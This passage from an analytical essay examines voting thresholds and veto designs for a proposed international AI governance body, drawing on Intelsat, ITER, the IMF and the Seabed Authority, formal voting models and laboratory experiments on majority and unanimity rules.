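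The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and ended the American veto. Under the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), votes depended on each member's use of the system, but no member of the board could cast more than 40%. The board had two ways to pass a substantive decision:

- at least four governors in favour, with two-thirds of the votes between them; or
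- all the governors except three in favour, whatever their share of the votes.

With 40%, the United States could prevent a two-thirds majority. But if all the other governors agreed, they could use the second route, so the United States needed three allies to block a decision. Under the agreement, the chairman settled disputes over which rule applied by deciding whether a question was substantive or procedural. Two-thirds of the governors present and voting, with one vote each, could overrule the chairman.

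Intelsat for AGI would also be an interim arrangement, with permanent terms to follow within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This promise may be worth less to the partners than it was in 1964. Forethought notes that American dominance in AI could grow over time, which would give the United States less reason to trade later influence for early control. Intelsat's interim agreement stayed in force until the permanent one replaced it, so delay would have favoured the United States. The United States still gave up its majority, but a government that already controlled AGI might not do the same.

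### The IMF, ITER and the Seabed Authority

At the IMF, the United States can block a redistribution of voting power as well as amendments to the charter. Members' quotas largely determine their votes, and changing them also needs 85% of the vote, according to Forethought's overview of international organisations. Investment decisions need only 70%. Developing countries complain that they have too few votes, and Forethought reports that the 85% rule is delaying changes.

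Even an 85% threshold like the IMF's would not give the smaller founders of the AI project a veto. If all 100 shares carried votes, the United States and the outsiders would hold exactly 85% and could pass a decision without them. High thresholds protect members with large holdings, so small members need a rule that counts them separately.

ITER's unanimity rule protects the fusion project's small contributors. Europe pays about 45% of the construction costs, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay about 9% each. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) requires unanimity to set the total budget, change how members share the costs, recommend amendments to the treaty or set the voting weights. Europe therefore cannot use its larger contribution to claim more voting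 power later without the other members' consent.

For most other matters, including the annual budget within the agreed total, the members first seek consensus and, failing that, hold a weighted vote. The treaty leaves the weights and the required majority to the council's own rules. If the weights matched the construction payments and a simple majority were enough, Europe would need one partner to win, and the other six members together could outvote it. The host must agree to decisions on safety and environmental matters, which gives Europe a veto because the reactor is in France. The United States might demand a similar veto in an AI project with half its data centres there.

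The International Seabed Authority uses chambers to protect groups of states without weighting their votes. According to Forethought, three of the chambers have four members each, and the fourth has twenty-four developing states. A majority in any one chamber can block a decision, so three of the four largest investors in deep-sea mining could defeat a proposal that the other thirty-three members supported. The United States stayed out despite this strong safeguard, and Forethought tentatively suggests that it did so because it wanted weighted voting. If so, a powerful state may refuse to join a body in which it needs the help of others to block decisions.

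### Would the partners have real power?

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) would give the United States a majority of the votes because the project would be impossible without it. The United States leads in AI, and the most likely alternative to an international project is a US-dominated one anyway. The core of the plan is a bargain in which other countries would influence a small number of decisions and the United States would run the project day to day. This should also make the project faster and less bureaucratic.

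The United States would gain money, foreign researchers and secure supplies of chips. Its partners could also pressure it, for example by threatening to withhold the machines that make advanced chips or sell them to China. Forethought argues that such threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would be giving up so little.

The main objection to the plan is that the eight partners could block a major decision if at least four of them agreed to, but could not start anything that the United States opposed. They would also lose the freedom to train frontier models outside the project, and with it much of their bargaining power. Forethought concedes that the United States "still controls the vast majority of what happens", but argues that these countries should join anyway because they would have even less influence if the United States built AGI alone.

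The plan's main political aim is to stop any single country from controlling superintelligence. A veto may be enough to achieve this, depending on what happens after it is used. Rules to stop the AI from being loyal to one country or person count as major decisions, but the draft does not specify whether development stops or continues without those rules if the founders cannot agree on them. The partners could still refuse to deploy the finished model. However, the draft does not define "deployment", and the United States could argue that using a model inside the project to speed up AI research does not count. The partners' veto would be much more valuable if the treaty prohibited all use of a model until the founders had agreed on the loyalty rules.

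### Replacing votes with keys

A government that controls the data centres could ignore a vote it had lost, so Forethought also proposes technical safeguards. The leaders of all the founders would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that using the weights would require two-thirds of the founders to agree.

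Existing cryptographic methods can divide a key into nine parts so that any six can restore it and any five reveal nothing. If each founder held one part, they would have equal power over the key, unlike in the votes. Any four could keep the weights locked. The United States would need five others to unlock them, but any six others could unlock them without it. The United States would have a veto over releasing the weights in the council but not over the key, so it would probably ask for a part that is always required to restore the key.

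The plan leaves open how often the founders would have to use the key. If they had to unlock the weights for every new use, any four of them could block ordinary decisions that the United States has enough votes to take. If they unlocked the weights once and left them unlocked, the country with the data centres might be able to copy them, and the key would offer no further protection. The shutdown switches raise a similar question, because if any founder could use one alone, each would have a veto over the whole project.

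Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider building voting rules into AI chips. Each chip would have a secure processor that enforces a set of rules, such as a ban on training very large models that have not passed safety tests. The chip would accept new rules only if enough governments had signed them cryptographically. A state could not leave such an agreement quickly, because it could not rewrite the rules on its own chips.

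In the basic version of Aarne and Petrie's proposal, a small group of major states or blocs must all sign, and each can veto a change, as the United States and China can in MIRI's November draft. They point out that no new restriction could pass until the most risk-tolerant signatory accepted it.

The alternative is a "k of n" rule, under which a change needs k of the n total votes. Members can block a change if they hold at least n − k + 1 votes, because fewer than k votes then remain. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as n − k, which is one too few. If a change needs 67 votes out of 100, a state with 34 votes can block it, but a state with 33 cannot, because the other members still have 67.

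A major state would have good reason to insist on a blocking share. Without one, the other members could pass a rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly in that state, perhaps to force it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie know of no clear way to guarantee neutral rules. They think a state might accept the risk if it could not predict whether it would be outvoted, but today's leading AI powers can probably predict that.

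Only a few states can each hold enough votes to block a decision, unless the threshold for passing one moves closer to unanimity. With 100 votes and a threshold of 67, two states can hold the 34 votes needed to block, but too few remain for a third. Giving three states a blocking share requires a threshold of at least 68, five states require 81, and ten require 91.

Deadlock over new rules would also stop the chips from working, because Aarne and Petrie want each set of rules to expire, perhaps after three months, so that every chip has to install the latest version. They propose letting a smaller number of signatories, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. With three signatories, any two could then keep the chips running, or refuse to extend the rules and threaten the third with a shutdown. If one signature were enough, a government could secretly extend the old rules for its own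 data centres after agreeing to stricter ones.

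## What formal models predict as the threshold rises

Aarne and Petrie calculate how many votes can block a change, but not how often members would block one or whether that would be good. Economists and political scientists have used mathematical models to study those questions since the 1960s. The models simplify how members behave, so they show what follows from those assumptions, not how governments will actually vote.

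### Decision cost and exploitation cost

*The Calculus of Consent*, a 1962 book on constitutions by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, asks which voting rule a person would choose before knowing what the votes would be about. The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* answers by weighing two costs against each other.

*Exploitation cost*, also called external cost, is the expected harm from unwelcome decisions. It is highest when any one member can act for the whole group, falls as more members have to agree, and is zero under unanimity because each member can block decisions that would harm it. *Decision cost* is the time and bargaining needed to reach the required level of agreement, and it rises with the threshold. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

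Decision cost rises slowly at first and steeply near unanimity. If a proposal needs only eight of fifteen votes and one member demands too much for its vote, the others can seek another member's vote instead. Under unanimity they cannot, so each member can hold out for most of the gain. Buchanan and Tullock count agreements that are never reached as part of decision cost, and think it might approach infinity in a large group.

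A later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, gives the example of towns where a fifth of the neighbouring owners can stop an exception to the zoning plan. Getting consent from 80% is much easier than getting it from everyone. Similarly, eight votes out of fifteen are easier to collect than eight out of eight, because another member's vote can replace a refusal. A council of two, like the one in MIRI's November draft, has no replacements either, though each government at least knows that its own refusal would be enough to lose it the benefits of a deal.

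Buchanan and Tullock conclude that no single threshold suits every decision. People will want something close to unanimity where a vote could take away their property, and will accept a much lower threshold for routine business. In an AI body, they would want near-unanimity for an order to close data centres but not for a new reporting form. Buchanan and Tullock also find nothing special about a simple majority among the possible thresholds.

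The threshold also affects who joins. If it is too low, a government may expect more harm from the body's decisions than from the problem the body is supposed to solve. If it is too high, bargaining uses up the benefits of membership. Joining is worthwhile only if the threshold falls between these two extremes, and for some governments there may be no such threshold.

Members can reduce exploitation cost without raising the voting threshold by allowing only rules that apply to every member, because a majority must then follow any rule it imposes on the minority. This works less well for a compute threshold, which formally applies to every member but affects only the few states with large developers.

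### A council of fifteen

To see how much the threshold matters, suppose each of a council's fifteen members favours a proposal with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and nobody abstains. The last column gives the share of all proposals that pass despite a particular member's opposition.

| Votes needed | Proposal passes | A given member is outvoted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 | 99.6% | 19.8% |
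| 10 of 15 | 93.9% | 17.4% |
| 12 of 15 | 64.8% | 9.0% |
| 15 of 15 | 3.5% | Never |
| 2 of 2 | 64.0% | Never |

Raising the threshold from eight votes to ten has little effect on minority protection or on how many proposals pass, because most members agree most of the time. Above ten, each extra required vote protects the minority more and blocks many more proposals. The two-member council passes about as many proposals as a fifteen-member council that needs twelve votes.

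The best threshold depends on how much members stand to gain or lose. Maggi and Morelli derive it for the case in which all supporters gain the same amount and all opponents lose the same amount. Ignoring the cost of bargaining, a proposal benefits the group as a whole if the share of members in favour is at least

loss ÷ (loss + gain).

If an opponent loses as much as a supporter gains, the best rule is a simple majority. If an opponent loses twice as much, the best rule is two-thirds, or ten votes in a fifteen-member body. If it loses four times as much, the best rule is four-fifths, or twelve votes. Unanimity is best only if a single opponent's loss is greater than the combined gains of the other fourteen members. An order that would destroy a country's AI industry could cause a loss that large, but an annual budget is unlikely to.

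The formula also omits differences between states. Posner and Sykes add two factors to Buchanan and Tullock's costs: how unequally states gain or lose from decisions, and how patient they are. A patient state can more easily accept a loss today because it values the votes it will win later. According to Forethought's summary, Posner and Sykes predict lower thresholds in organisations whose members are alike and patient. They expect rich states to be more patient, so they predict lower thresholds in organisations of rich states than in those with poor or mixed membership. On this reasoning, a body that included both states with leading AI developers and states with no AI developers would need a fairly high threshold.

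However, a high threshold is a crude form of protection because it ignores the size of a member's loss. If fourteen members each gain 1 from a proposal and the fifteenth loses 20, the group loses 6 overall, and unanimity rightly lets the fifteenth member block the proposal. But it would also let that member block the proposal over a loss of only 0.1.

Posner and Sykes suggest that *quadratic voting* could in theory solve this problem. Members pay the square of the number of votes they buy, so one vote costs 1 and ten votes cost 100. Members with more at stake buy more votes, and the member facing a loss of 20 would outvote the other fourteen. Posner and Sykes concede that the system may be too new or unusual for governments to adopt soon. Governments also differ greatly in wealth, so the votes would partly measure how much each could afford to pay.

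### Blocs and bargains

Governments do not vote independently, because they have allies and often rely on the same intelligence and scientific advice. If the fifteen members formed three blocs of five that always voted together, and each bloc favoured a proposal with probability 0.8, 51% of proposals would pass under unanimity instead of 3.5%, and 90% would pass under a simple majority instead of 99.6%. Requiring eight votes would have the same effect as requiring ten, since both would need two blocs. In *The Value of Formalism*, Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2013) rework Buchanan and Tullock's argument to cover voters who belong to groups.

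A sponsor that expects to lose will usually redraft or withdraw its proposal before the vote, so a real council will pass a larger share of the proposals it votes on than these calculations suggest. A council that works by unanimity might pass everything put to a vote and still achieve very little, because its members never propose anything ambitious.

Side payments can also help a proposal pass under unanimity. If fourteen members each gain 1 and the fifteenth loses 5, the fourteen could give it 6 and still be 8 better off together. In an AI body, the payment might be access to chips or a share of a joint project's profits. But the fifteenth member could demand almost 14, and members that favoured the proposal could pretend to oppose it to be paid as well. If fourteen votes were enough, the majority could pass the proposal without paying anyone, which would be quicker but would leave the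 fifteenth member uncompensated.

### Coleman's measure

The figure of 0.8 is an assumption, and a body's ability to act depends heavily on it. In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed a measure that uses only the voting rule. He defined the *power of a collectivity to act* as the share of all possible combinations of yes and no votes that would pass a proposal, which equals the probability of passing if every member voted by tossing a fair coin. He also defined two powers for individual members. A member's power to prevent action is the share of passing combinations that would fail if it switched to no, and its power to initiate action is the share of failing combinations that would pass if it switched to yes.

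| Votes needed | Body's power to act | Member's power to prevent | Member's power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 | 50% | 21% | 21% |
| 10 of 15 | 15% | 40% | 7% |
| 12 of 15 | 1.8% | 63% | 1.1% |
| 15 of 15 | 0.003% | 100% | 0.003% |
| 2 of 2 | 25% | 100% | 33% |

A higher threshold makes it easier for each member to block a proposal and harder to get one passed. That would suit a government that mainly fears new restrictions, but not one that wants the body to respond to new dangers. The UN Security Council requires nine votes and gives five members a veto. If nobody abstains, its power to act is 2.6%, close to that of a fifteen-member council without vetoes that requires twelve votes.

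The measure gives a combination of votes in which allies oppose each other the same probability as one in which they vote together. It is useful for comparing rules in theory but does not predict how many decisions a body will take.

### The default outcome

Whether a body would be cautious or permissive depends on what happens when a vote fails, as in the earlier example of the 12-member council. None of these figures shows which it would be. The effect is greatest under unanimity, where any one member can block a training run if the vote is on permitting it, or allow the run if the vote is on forbidding it.

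The next table shows the results for a council whose members each judge whether a run is dangerous and vote according to that judgment. Each member is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others.

| Rule | A dangerous run goes ahead | A safe run is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 8 votes to permit | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 votes to permit | 0.01% | 6.1% |
| 15 votes to permit | Almost never | 96.5% |
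| 8 votes to forbid | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 votes to forbid | 6.1% | 0.01% |
| 15 votes to forbid | 96.5% | Almost never |

When eight votes are required, the default makes no difference because one side always has a majority. It matters more as the threshold rises, and under unanimity it determines almost every outcome. With equally competent members, a unanimity rule stops nearly all safe runs if a vote is needed to allow them, and lets through nearly all dangerous ones if a vote is needed to block them.

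A treaty can therefore set a high threshold for permitting an activity and a low one for prohibiting it if its members want to be cautious. It can also make a decision expire unless the council renews it, so that the council must vote to keep a rule rather than to change it. Under MIRI's November draft, disagreement between the two governments prevents a training run but ends an emergency limit.

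The default also affects bargaining. Under unanimity, the member that likes the default best can wait, while the others have to offer it something to get its vote. A fixed compute threshold permits more capable models as training methods improve, so waiting becomes more attractive over time to a government that wants looser limits.

### The unilateralist's curse

The bottom row of the table illustrates the unilateralist's curse, described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). When each member of a group can take an action alone, the action happens if the most optimistic member thinks it is a good idea. If any one of fifteen laboratories can release a harmful model, and each independently has a 0.2 probability of wrongly judging it safe, the probability that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%.

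The laboratories in this example are unbiased, want to do the right thing and are usually correct, but the outcome depends on the highest of their estimates, not the average. This effect appears even in small groups. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person's estimate of an action's value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single person would go ahead about 16% of the time, and at least one of four people acting separately would do so about half the time.

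The curse also applies when any one member can block a beneficial proposal. If each of fifteen members wrongly objects with probability 0.2, the chance that at least one blocks it is again about 96%. Bostrom and colleagues cite Security Council vetoes as possible examples. They accept that some vetoes reflect national interests, but think others may come from honest disagreement about what is best for everyone.

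Members could share their evidence before acting, or each could be more cautious than it would be alone. In one version of the model, four people should each act only if they estimate the action's value to be at least 1, rather than just above zero. Letting an arbitrarily chosen person decide, such as the tallest, would also remove the bias, but the outcome would then depend on that person's judgement. A majority vote does better because a few extreme opinions cannot determine the result. In the fifteen-member example, it reduces the chance of a harmful release from 96% to 0.4%.

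That is a strong argument against both unanimity and unilateral action, but it depends on the members' errors being independent. If all fifteen had trusted the same faulty safety test, they would be wrong together 20% of the time, and no voting rule would help.

Bostrom and colleagues are also unsure who should vote. A vote among those able to take the action is easy to organise, but it may be biased in favour of acting, because those who thought the action unwise may never have developed the ability. A council of leading AI powers would have this problem, since it would leave out any government that had decided not to develop advanced AI because of the risks. Including everyone affected would avoid this. But a state that would ignore an unfavourable result should perhaps not have a vote, since only the other states would be giving up their freedom to act.

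### When members think about how others will vote

The table assumes that members vote for whatever they individually believe. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that a sensible juror might not. In its model, requiring a unanimous verdict can make juries likely both to convict innocent defendants and to acquit guilty ones, and a larger jury can convict the innocent more often. Many people think instead that unanimity protects innocent defendants but acquits more guilty ones.

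The same argument applies to a fifteen-member council that must agree unanimously before a training run can start. Suppose one member's experts think the run is dangerous. That member's vote matters only if the other fourteen all vote yes, since otherwise the run is stopped anyway. But if fourteen others have concluded that the run is safe, its own experts are probably mistaken, so it should vote yes. The other members can reason the same way, which makes a yes vote much weaker evidence that the run is safe. In equilibrium, where no member can do better by changing its strategy, members with an unfavourable report vote yes some of the time.

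If half of all runs proposed to the fifteen-member council are dangerous, each member's report is right 80% of the time, and members consider the two errors equally bad, the model predicts that a member with an unfavourable report votes yes 85% of the time. Under unanimity, the council approves 14% of dangerous runs and stops 37% of safe ones, whereas a simple majority would misjudge only 0.4% of each. A three-member council that needed unanimity would approve 8% of dangerous runs, so adding twelve members with vetoes makes this error more common.

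Members of an AI council might reasonably think that approving a dangerous run is much worse than stopping a safe one. If they considered it nine times as bad, a unanimity rule would approve 0.7% of dangerous runs and stop 66% of safe ones. Requiring nine votes would still do better on both counts, approving 0.08% of dangerous runs and stopping 1.8% of safe ones.

These results assume that members share a goal, receive separate evidence and vote without talking to each other. The last assumption is the least realistic for an international body, where delegates may negotiate for months. If the fifteen governments really shared a goal, they could compare their fifteen reports and all vote the way most of them pointed, so the threshold would hardly matter.

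Discussion helps less when goals differ. A government with a domestic developer waiting for approval has a reason to withhold an unfavourable report, and other governments have a reason to doubt a favourable one. But such a government would also not vote as the model assumes, so the size of the effect in practice is hard to judge. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* found in the laboratory that many individuals voted strategically under unanimity, although not all group decisions matched the theory.

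### When outvoted states comply

In all these models, a decision takes effect once it passes. Maggi and Morelli drop that assumption because international bodies usually lack outside enforcement. In their model, a group of states can take a joint action that works only if they all take part. Each state knows privately whether the joint action would leave it better or worse off. The states vote, and then each decides whether to act.

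If states vote on a joint action only once, an outvoted state will refuse to take part, because it would lose more than it gained by acting. The action then fails for everyone. The best the group can do is require unanimity and act only when every member is in favour. This rule needs no enforcement, because no member has to act against its own interest.

A majority rule becomes possible if the states expect to make many decisions together. An outvoted state may then comply because defying the decision would end the cooperation, or get it expelled. It complies if

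loss from complying ≤ δ ÷ (1 − δ) × average gain per decision.

The discount factor, δ, is how much a government values the next decision compared with the present one. It is higher when governments are patient, expect to stay in power and often make decisions together.

Suppose that in the fifteen-member council a supporter gains 1 from a decision, an opponent loses 2, and ten votes are needed. A member then gains an average of about 0.42 per proposal, counting both those it supports and those it opposes. If the council votes once a year and δ is 0.95, future cooperation is worth 19 × 0.42, or about 7.9. An outvoted member would therefore accept a loss of 2 but defy a rare order that imposed a loss of 10, such as one to close its largest data centres. If the council voted only once every four years, future cooperation would be worth about 1.8, and outvoted members would defy even ordinary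 decisions.

In this model, raising the threshold does not make compliance easier unless the new rule is unanimity. Under a rule requiring fourteen votes, the one outvoted member still loses 2 by complying, but it has less reason to comply than under a ten-vote rule because the council passes so few proposals that future cooperation is worth only 2.7 instead of 7.9. The optimal rule is therefore either the one given by the formula for gains and losses or, if states would not obey that rule, unanimity.

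A majority rule is easier to sustain when members usually want the same things, because they then gain more from cooperating and lose more by defying a vote. This is a little surprising, since members who agree might seem better able to live with unanimity. Payments to outvoted states also help, provided the states that promised them are willing to pay. An organisation can also limit majority voting to certain issues. Maggi and Morelli find that, for moderately patient states, it is best to decide minor issues by majority and the most sensitive ones unanimously, as in the European Union.

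Their main model treats all members alike, but they suggest, without proving it, that when some states have less to lose from a breakdown, the best rule may give vetoes to those states alone. In an AI body, this would be an argument for giving vetoes to the United States and China but not to every member, since sanctions or expulsion would probably hurt those two less than the others.

The case for unanimity has a weakness that matters particularly for AI. In Maggi and Morelli's model, a state that votes for an action has no reason to cheat, because the action produces nothing unless every state takes part. They deliberately leave out situations in which a state can benefit from others' efforts without contributing. A ban on advanced AI could be such a situation. A government might sincerely prefer that nobody build it, vote for the ban, and then be tempted to become the only one that does.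 Even a unanimous ban would then need inspections and penalties.

If reliable enforcement existed, the model would usually predict some form of majority rule. Chips that automatically applied the council's rules, as Aarne and Petrie propose, might provide that enforcement if no state could tamper with them or make its own.

### What the models leave out

Most of this theory assumes that members choose the voting rule without knowing which side of future votes they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock warn that their analysis has little relevance where coalitions are permanent and one already has the upper hand. Governments already know that limits on AI would fall mainly on the United States and China rather than on states without large developers. Each government will therefore judge a proposed threshold by the decisions it expects that threshold to produce, and the negotiations may not produce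 the threshold best for the group.

The models also take the list of proposals as given. In the September MIRI draft, the secretariat proposes changes to the technical limits, so it could block a popular change by never proposing it. The models either leave out the time needed to reach a decision or count it like any other drawback. A delay of a few weeks in approving an inspection could have the same effect as refusing it.

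Finally, most of the calculations assume that the council votes on each question only once, but a developer whose run is rejected can apply again. Under simple majority, a dangerous run has a 0.4% chance of approval at each attempt. If the developer applied every month and members judged the run afresh each time, the chance of approval within a year would be about 5%. If approval required ten votes, the chance within a year would be about 0.14%, and most safe runs rejected the first time would pass the second. Real governments would remember their earlier verdict, so the difference would be smaller. Still, where developers can reapply and an approval cannot be undone, there is a case for requiring more than a simple majority to permit a run, or for limiting how often the council has to consider the same run.

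## Laboratory experiments on majority and unanimity rules

Laboratory experiments can test some of these predictions. Experimenters give small groups a decision to make, change only the voting rule, and pay participants according to the outcome. The groups may have to judge a fact, divide a sum of money, or protect a shared resource. An AI governance body would face similar tasks in judging whether a training run was safe, dividing a joint project's profits, or holding its members to a common limit.

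### Judging a fact

Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted that juries would convict more innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested this on juries of three and six, with and without discussion before the vote. As predicted, a large fraction of jurors under unanimity voted to convict even when their own evidence pointed to innocence. But contrary to the prediction, juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. The experimenters could explain both results with a model that allows for voting errors, since a single mistaken vote to acquit prevents a conviction under unanimity but not necessarily under majority rule.

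Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, compared unanimity with a majority rule that also gives every member a veto. Under the second rule, a member can vote no without blocking the proposal. The experiment had 48 sessions at the University of Bonn, each with 18 students who played 50 rounds in groups of nine. In each round, a computer picked one of two jars at random. In the main version, one jar held 70 blue balls and 30 red ones, and the other held the reverse. Each member privately saw one ball from the chosen jar, and the group then voted without discussion on which jar it was. Red was the default, so choosing blue was like passing a proposal. All nine members earned the same amount, which was higher if the group was right.

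The table shows how often groups were wrong in the last 25 rounds. Even a group that pooled its nine balls perfectly would be wrong 9.9% of the time, because sometimes most of the balls drawn are the wrong colour.

| Rule for choosing blue | Wrong decisions | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 12.3% | 9.9% |
| Majority, and nobody vetoes | 12.7% | 9.9% |
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 34.0% |

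Under unanimity, almost all the mistakes were failures to choose blue. Since the two jars were equally likely, groups must have rejected blue in roughly three-quarters of the rounds with a blue jar. In theory, members who saw a red ball should have voted for blue 77% of the time, and groups should have wrongly chosen blue in about a fifth of the rounds with a red jar. In practice, members who saw a red ball voted for blue only 53% of the time, and 31% of participants blocked blue every time they saw one.

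Unanimity therefore made these groups more reluctant to act than the theory predicts. If training runs needed a council's approval and its members behaved similarly, the council would approve fewer dangerous runs than predicted but block more safe ones.

When members could vote no without blocking, those who saw a red ball used their veto only 2% of the time. But when the experimenters kept the same three options and labelled the veto "red" and the ordinary no vote "abstain", members with a red ball blocked blue 28% of the time, and the share of wrong decisions rose to 36.3%. Bouton and colleagues doubt that new labels would affect experienced voters, such as Security Council members.

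They recommend that bodies using unanimity switch to majority rule with a veto. The switch would make no difference to a council of two, like the one in MIRI's November draft, because a majority of two is both members. It could help a larger council in which every major power insists on a veto.

Plain majority rule did much worse in a second version of the experiment, where a single red ball was strong evidence that the jar was red. The blue jar held 99 blue balls and one red, while the red jar held 30 red balls and 70 blue. Groups were wrong 29.3% of the time under majority rule, 13.3% under majority rule with a veto and 10.0% under unanimity. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. This supports giving each member a veto over training runs if one government's warning is very likely to be correct, at least when the others cannot examine its evidence.

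The voting rule matters less when members can talk before they vote. Goeree and Yariv compared simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity rules in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011), using groups whose members had common or conflicting interests. Without discussion, the rules led to significantly different outcomes, as theory predicts. With discussion, the differences shrank and decisions improved under every rule. On questions of fact, an AI council's exact threshold may therefore matter less than it does in calculations that assume voters don't talk to each other, unless governments hide their evidence.

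*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* found that jurors behaved significantly differently when they voted one after another than when they voted together, although in theory unanimity should have the same drawback under both procedures. A council that calls on its members in turn might therefore reach different decisions from one whose members vote simultaneously, even with the same threshold.

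### Dividing gains

Buchanan and Tullock argued that unanimity encourages members to hold out for a larger share. But a member might instead accept a poor offer to avoid being the one who blocks the deal. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, tested this at the University of Oxford, with two sessions of twelve students for each set of rules.

Groups of three had £20 to share. In each round the computer chose one member at random to propose a division, and all three voted on it. If the proposal failed, the sum shrank by 10% and a new round began. In theory, the first proposal should pass immediately under either rule. Under majority rule the proposer should keep about 70%, give about 30% to one partner and leave the third member with nothing. Under unanimity the proposer should offer about 30% to each of the others.

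Participants were more likely to reject a given offer under unanimity than under majority rule, which supports Buchanan and Tullock's argument about holding out. Agreement took longer under unanimity, both because of these rejections and because all three members had to accept. But the divisions were more equal, and every member received something.

Together, the two causes of delay can have a large effect. Suppose each of the two members who receive an offer accepts it with probability 0.8. Under majority rule the offer fails only if both refuse, which happens 4% of the time. Under unanimity it fails if either refuses, which happens 36% of the time. If unanimity also makes members tougher, so that each accepts with probability 0.7, the offer fails 51% of the time. If the group is dividing £20 and the sum shrinks by 10% each round, delay would cost it an average of 8p under majority rule,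 £1.07 under unanimity, and £1.89 under unanimity with tougher members.

*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) reports that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules, and that unanimity caused more delay than majority rule in both small and large groups. Miller and Vanberg had expected unanimity to hinder agreement relatively more in the larger groups, but it did not. This gives some reason to doubt that adding members with vetoes makes bargaining as difficult as Buchanan and Tullock feared, although the experiment did not involve real diplomacy.

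Giving a veto to only one member also has drawbacks. Miller and Vanberg describe an experiment by Kagel and colleagues (2010) in which one member of each group of three could block any division that the majority supported. That member received a larger share, whether it was proposing or responding, and the groups took longer to agree. The result suggests that a great power with a veto in an AI project could use it to obtain a larger share of the profits, as well as to block decisions that threatened its security.

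Members' bargaining power also depends on what they would receive if talks collapsed. Suppose three governments can share gains worth 100, and that without a deal the first would get 40 and the other two 10 each. Under unanimity, the first government can refuse any share below 40. Under majority rule, the other two can make a deal without it, and each has a reason to do so because the other would accept a smaller share than the first government would. A strong fallback position is therefore an advantage under unanimity but can be a disadvantage under majority rule. A state that could build advanced AI alone would have such a position, and so a reason to prefer unanimity.

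*Legislative bargaining with costly communication* reports an experiment in which members had equal fallback payments in some groups and unequal ones in others. Members could talk before each proposal, but every second of talk raised the chance that the game would end and leave them with only those payments. They still talked longer under unanimity than under majority rule.

In all these games, waiting can only reduce what the group has to share. But waiting is sometimes worthwhile, for example if a few more months of testing would show whether a model is safe to deploy. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* cites theoretical work in which majority rule, unlike unanimity, leads groups to agree too early when the gains are likely to grow. A member of the current majority may settle immediately because it could be left out of a better deal later. Slow agreement is therefore a weaker objection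 to unanimity when the default is safe and the evidence is improving.

### Protecting a shared resource

Members of an AI agreement might all benefit from a limit that each is tempted to exceed. Hauser, Rand and colleagues studied a similar temptation in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), using a game about a resource that passes from one group to the next. The Harvard Gazette (2014) reported that the players took part online.

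Each group of five received a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If the group took 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each group, there was an 80% chance that another would follow. Players who took less therefore earned less money, and the benefit went only to strangers in later groups.

When players chose individually, 68% of them took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but in most groups a minority used up the resource. Of the 18 pools that went on to a second group, only four had refilled, and no refilled pool reached the fourth group.

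In a second version, each player voted for an amount and everyone had to take the median of the five votes. All twenty pools survived until their games ended. Voting restrained the players who wanted to take more and reassured those willing to hold back only if others did. The share of players who chose 10 units or fewer rose from 68% to 88%.

A rough calculation separates the two effects. Suppose each of five players is either a cooperator, who wants to take 10 units, or a defector, who wants to take 20. A limit of 10 units each applies only if enough of the five support it. The table gives the chance that a group adopts the limit.

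| Votes needed for the limit | 68% cooperators | 88% cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 81% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 49% | 89% |
| 5 of 5 | 15% | 53% |

When 68% of players are cooperators, moving from unanimity to a simple majority raises the chance from 15% to 81%, and the extra cooperation raises it to 99%. Hauser and colleagues did not test the two higher thresholds. The figures for those thresholds also assume that players who fail to agree on a limit can take as much as they like.

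A third version made the vote binding on only three of the five players. The other two did not learn the result and took as much as they wanted. This worked much less well than voting that bound everyone. The experimenters then simulated 10,000 pools by drawing at random from the players' decisions. After fifteen groups, 84% of the pools survived with full voting but only 1.5% with partial voting. These figures correspond to about a 99% chance of surviving each group with full voting and a 76% chance with partial voting, a difference that compounded over the fifteen groups.

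An AI agreement that left out a major developer would have the same weakness. Its members could adopt a strict compute threshold by a large majority, but the outsider could continue training larger models. Members that would otherwise have accepted the limit might then refuse it for fear of falling behind. Hauser and colleagues make a similar comparison with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which they describe as only partially binding.

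An outsider could do even more damage with AI. If one of the two free players takes 20 units and the other takes 10, the three voters can still save the pool by taking about 6.7 units each. Members of a ban on superintelligence cannot compensate in this way, because restricting their own research further does not prevent an outsider from building it. They might still gain time if the outsider was far behind, and they could impose sanctions or withhold chips, options the players did not have. The experiment therefore supports bringing every leading developer into an agreement, but it does not show which voting rule would make them more willing to join.

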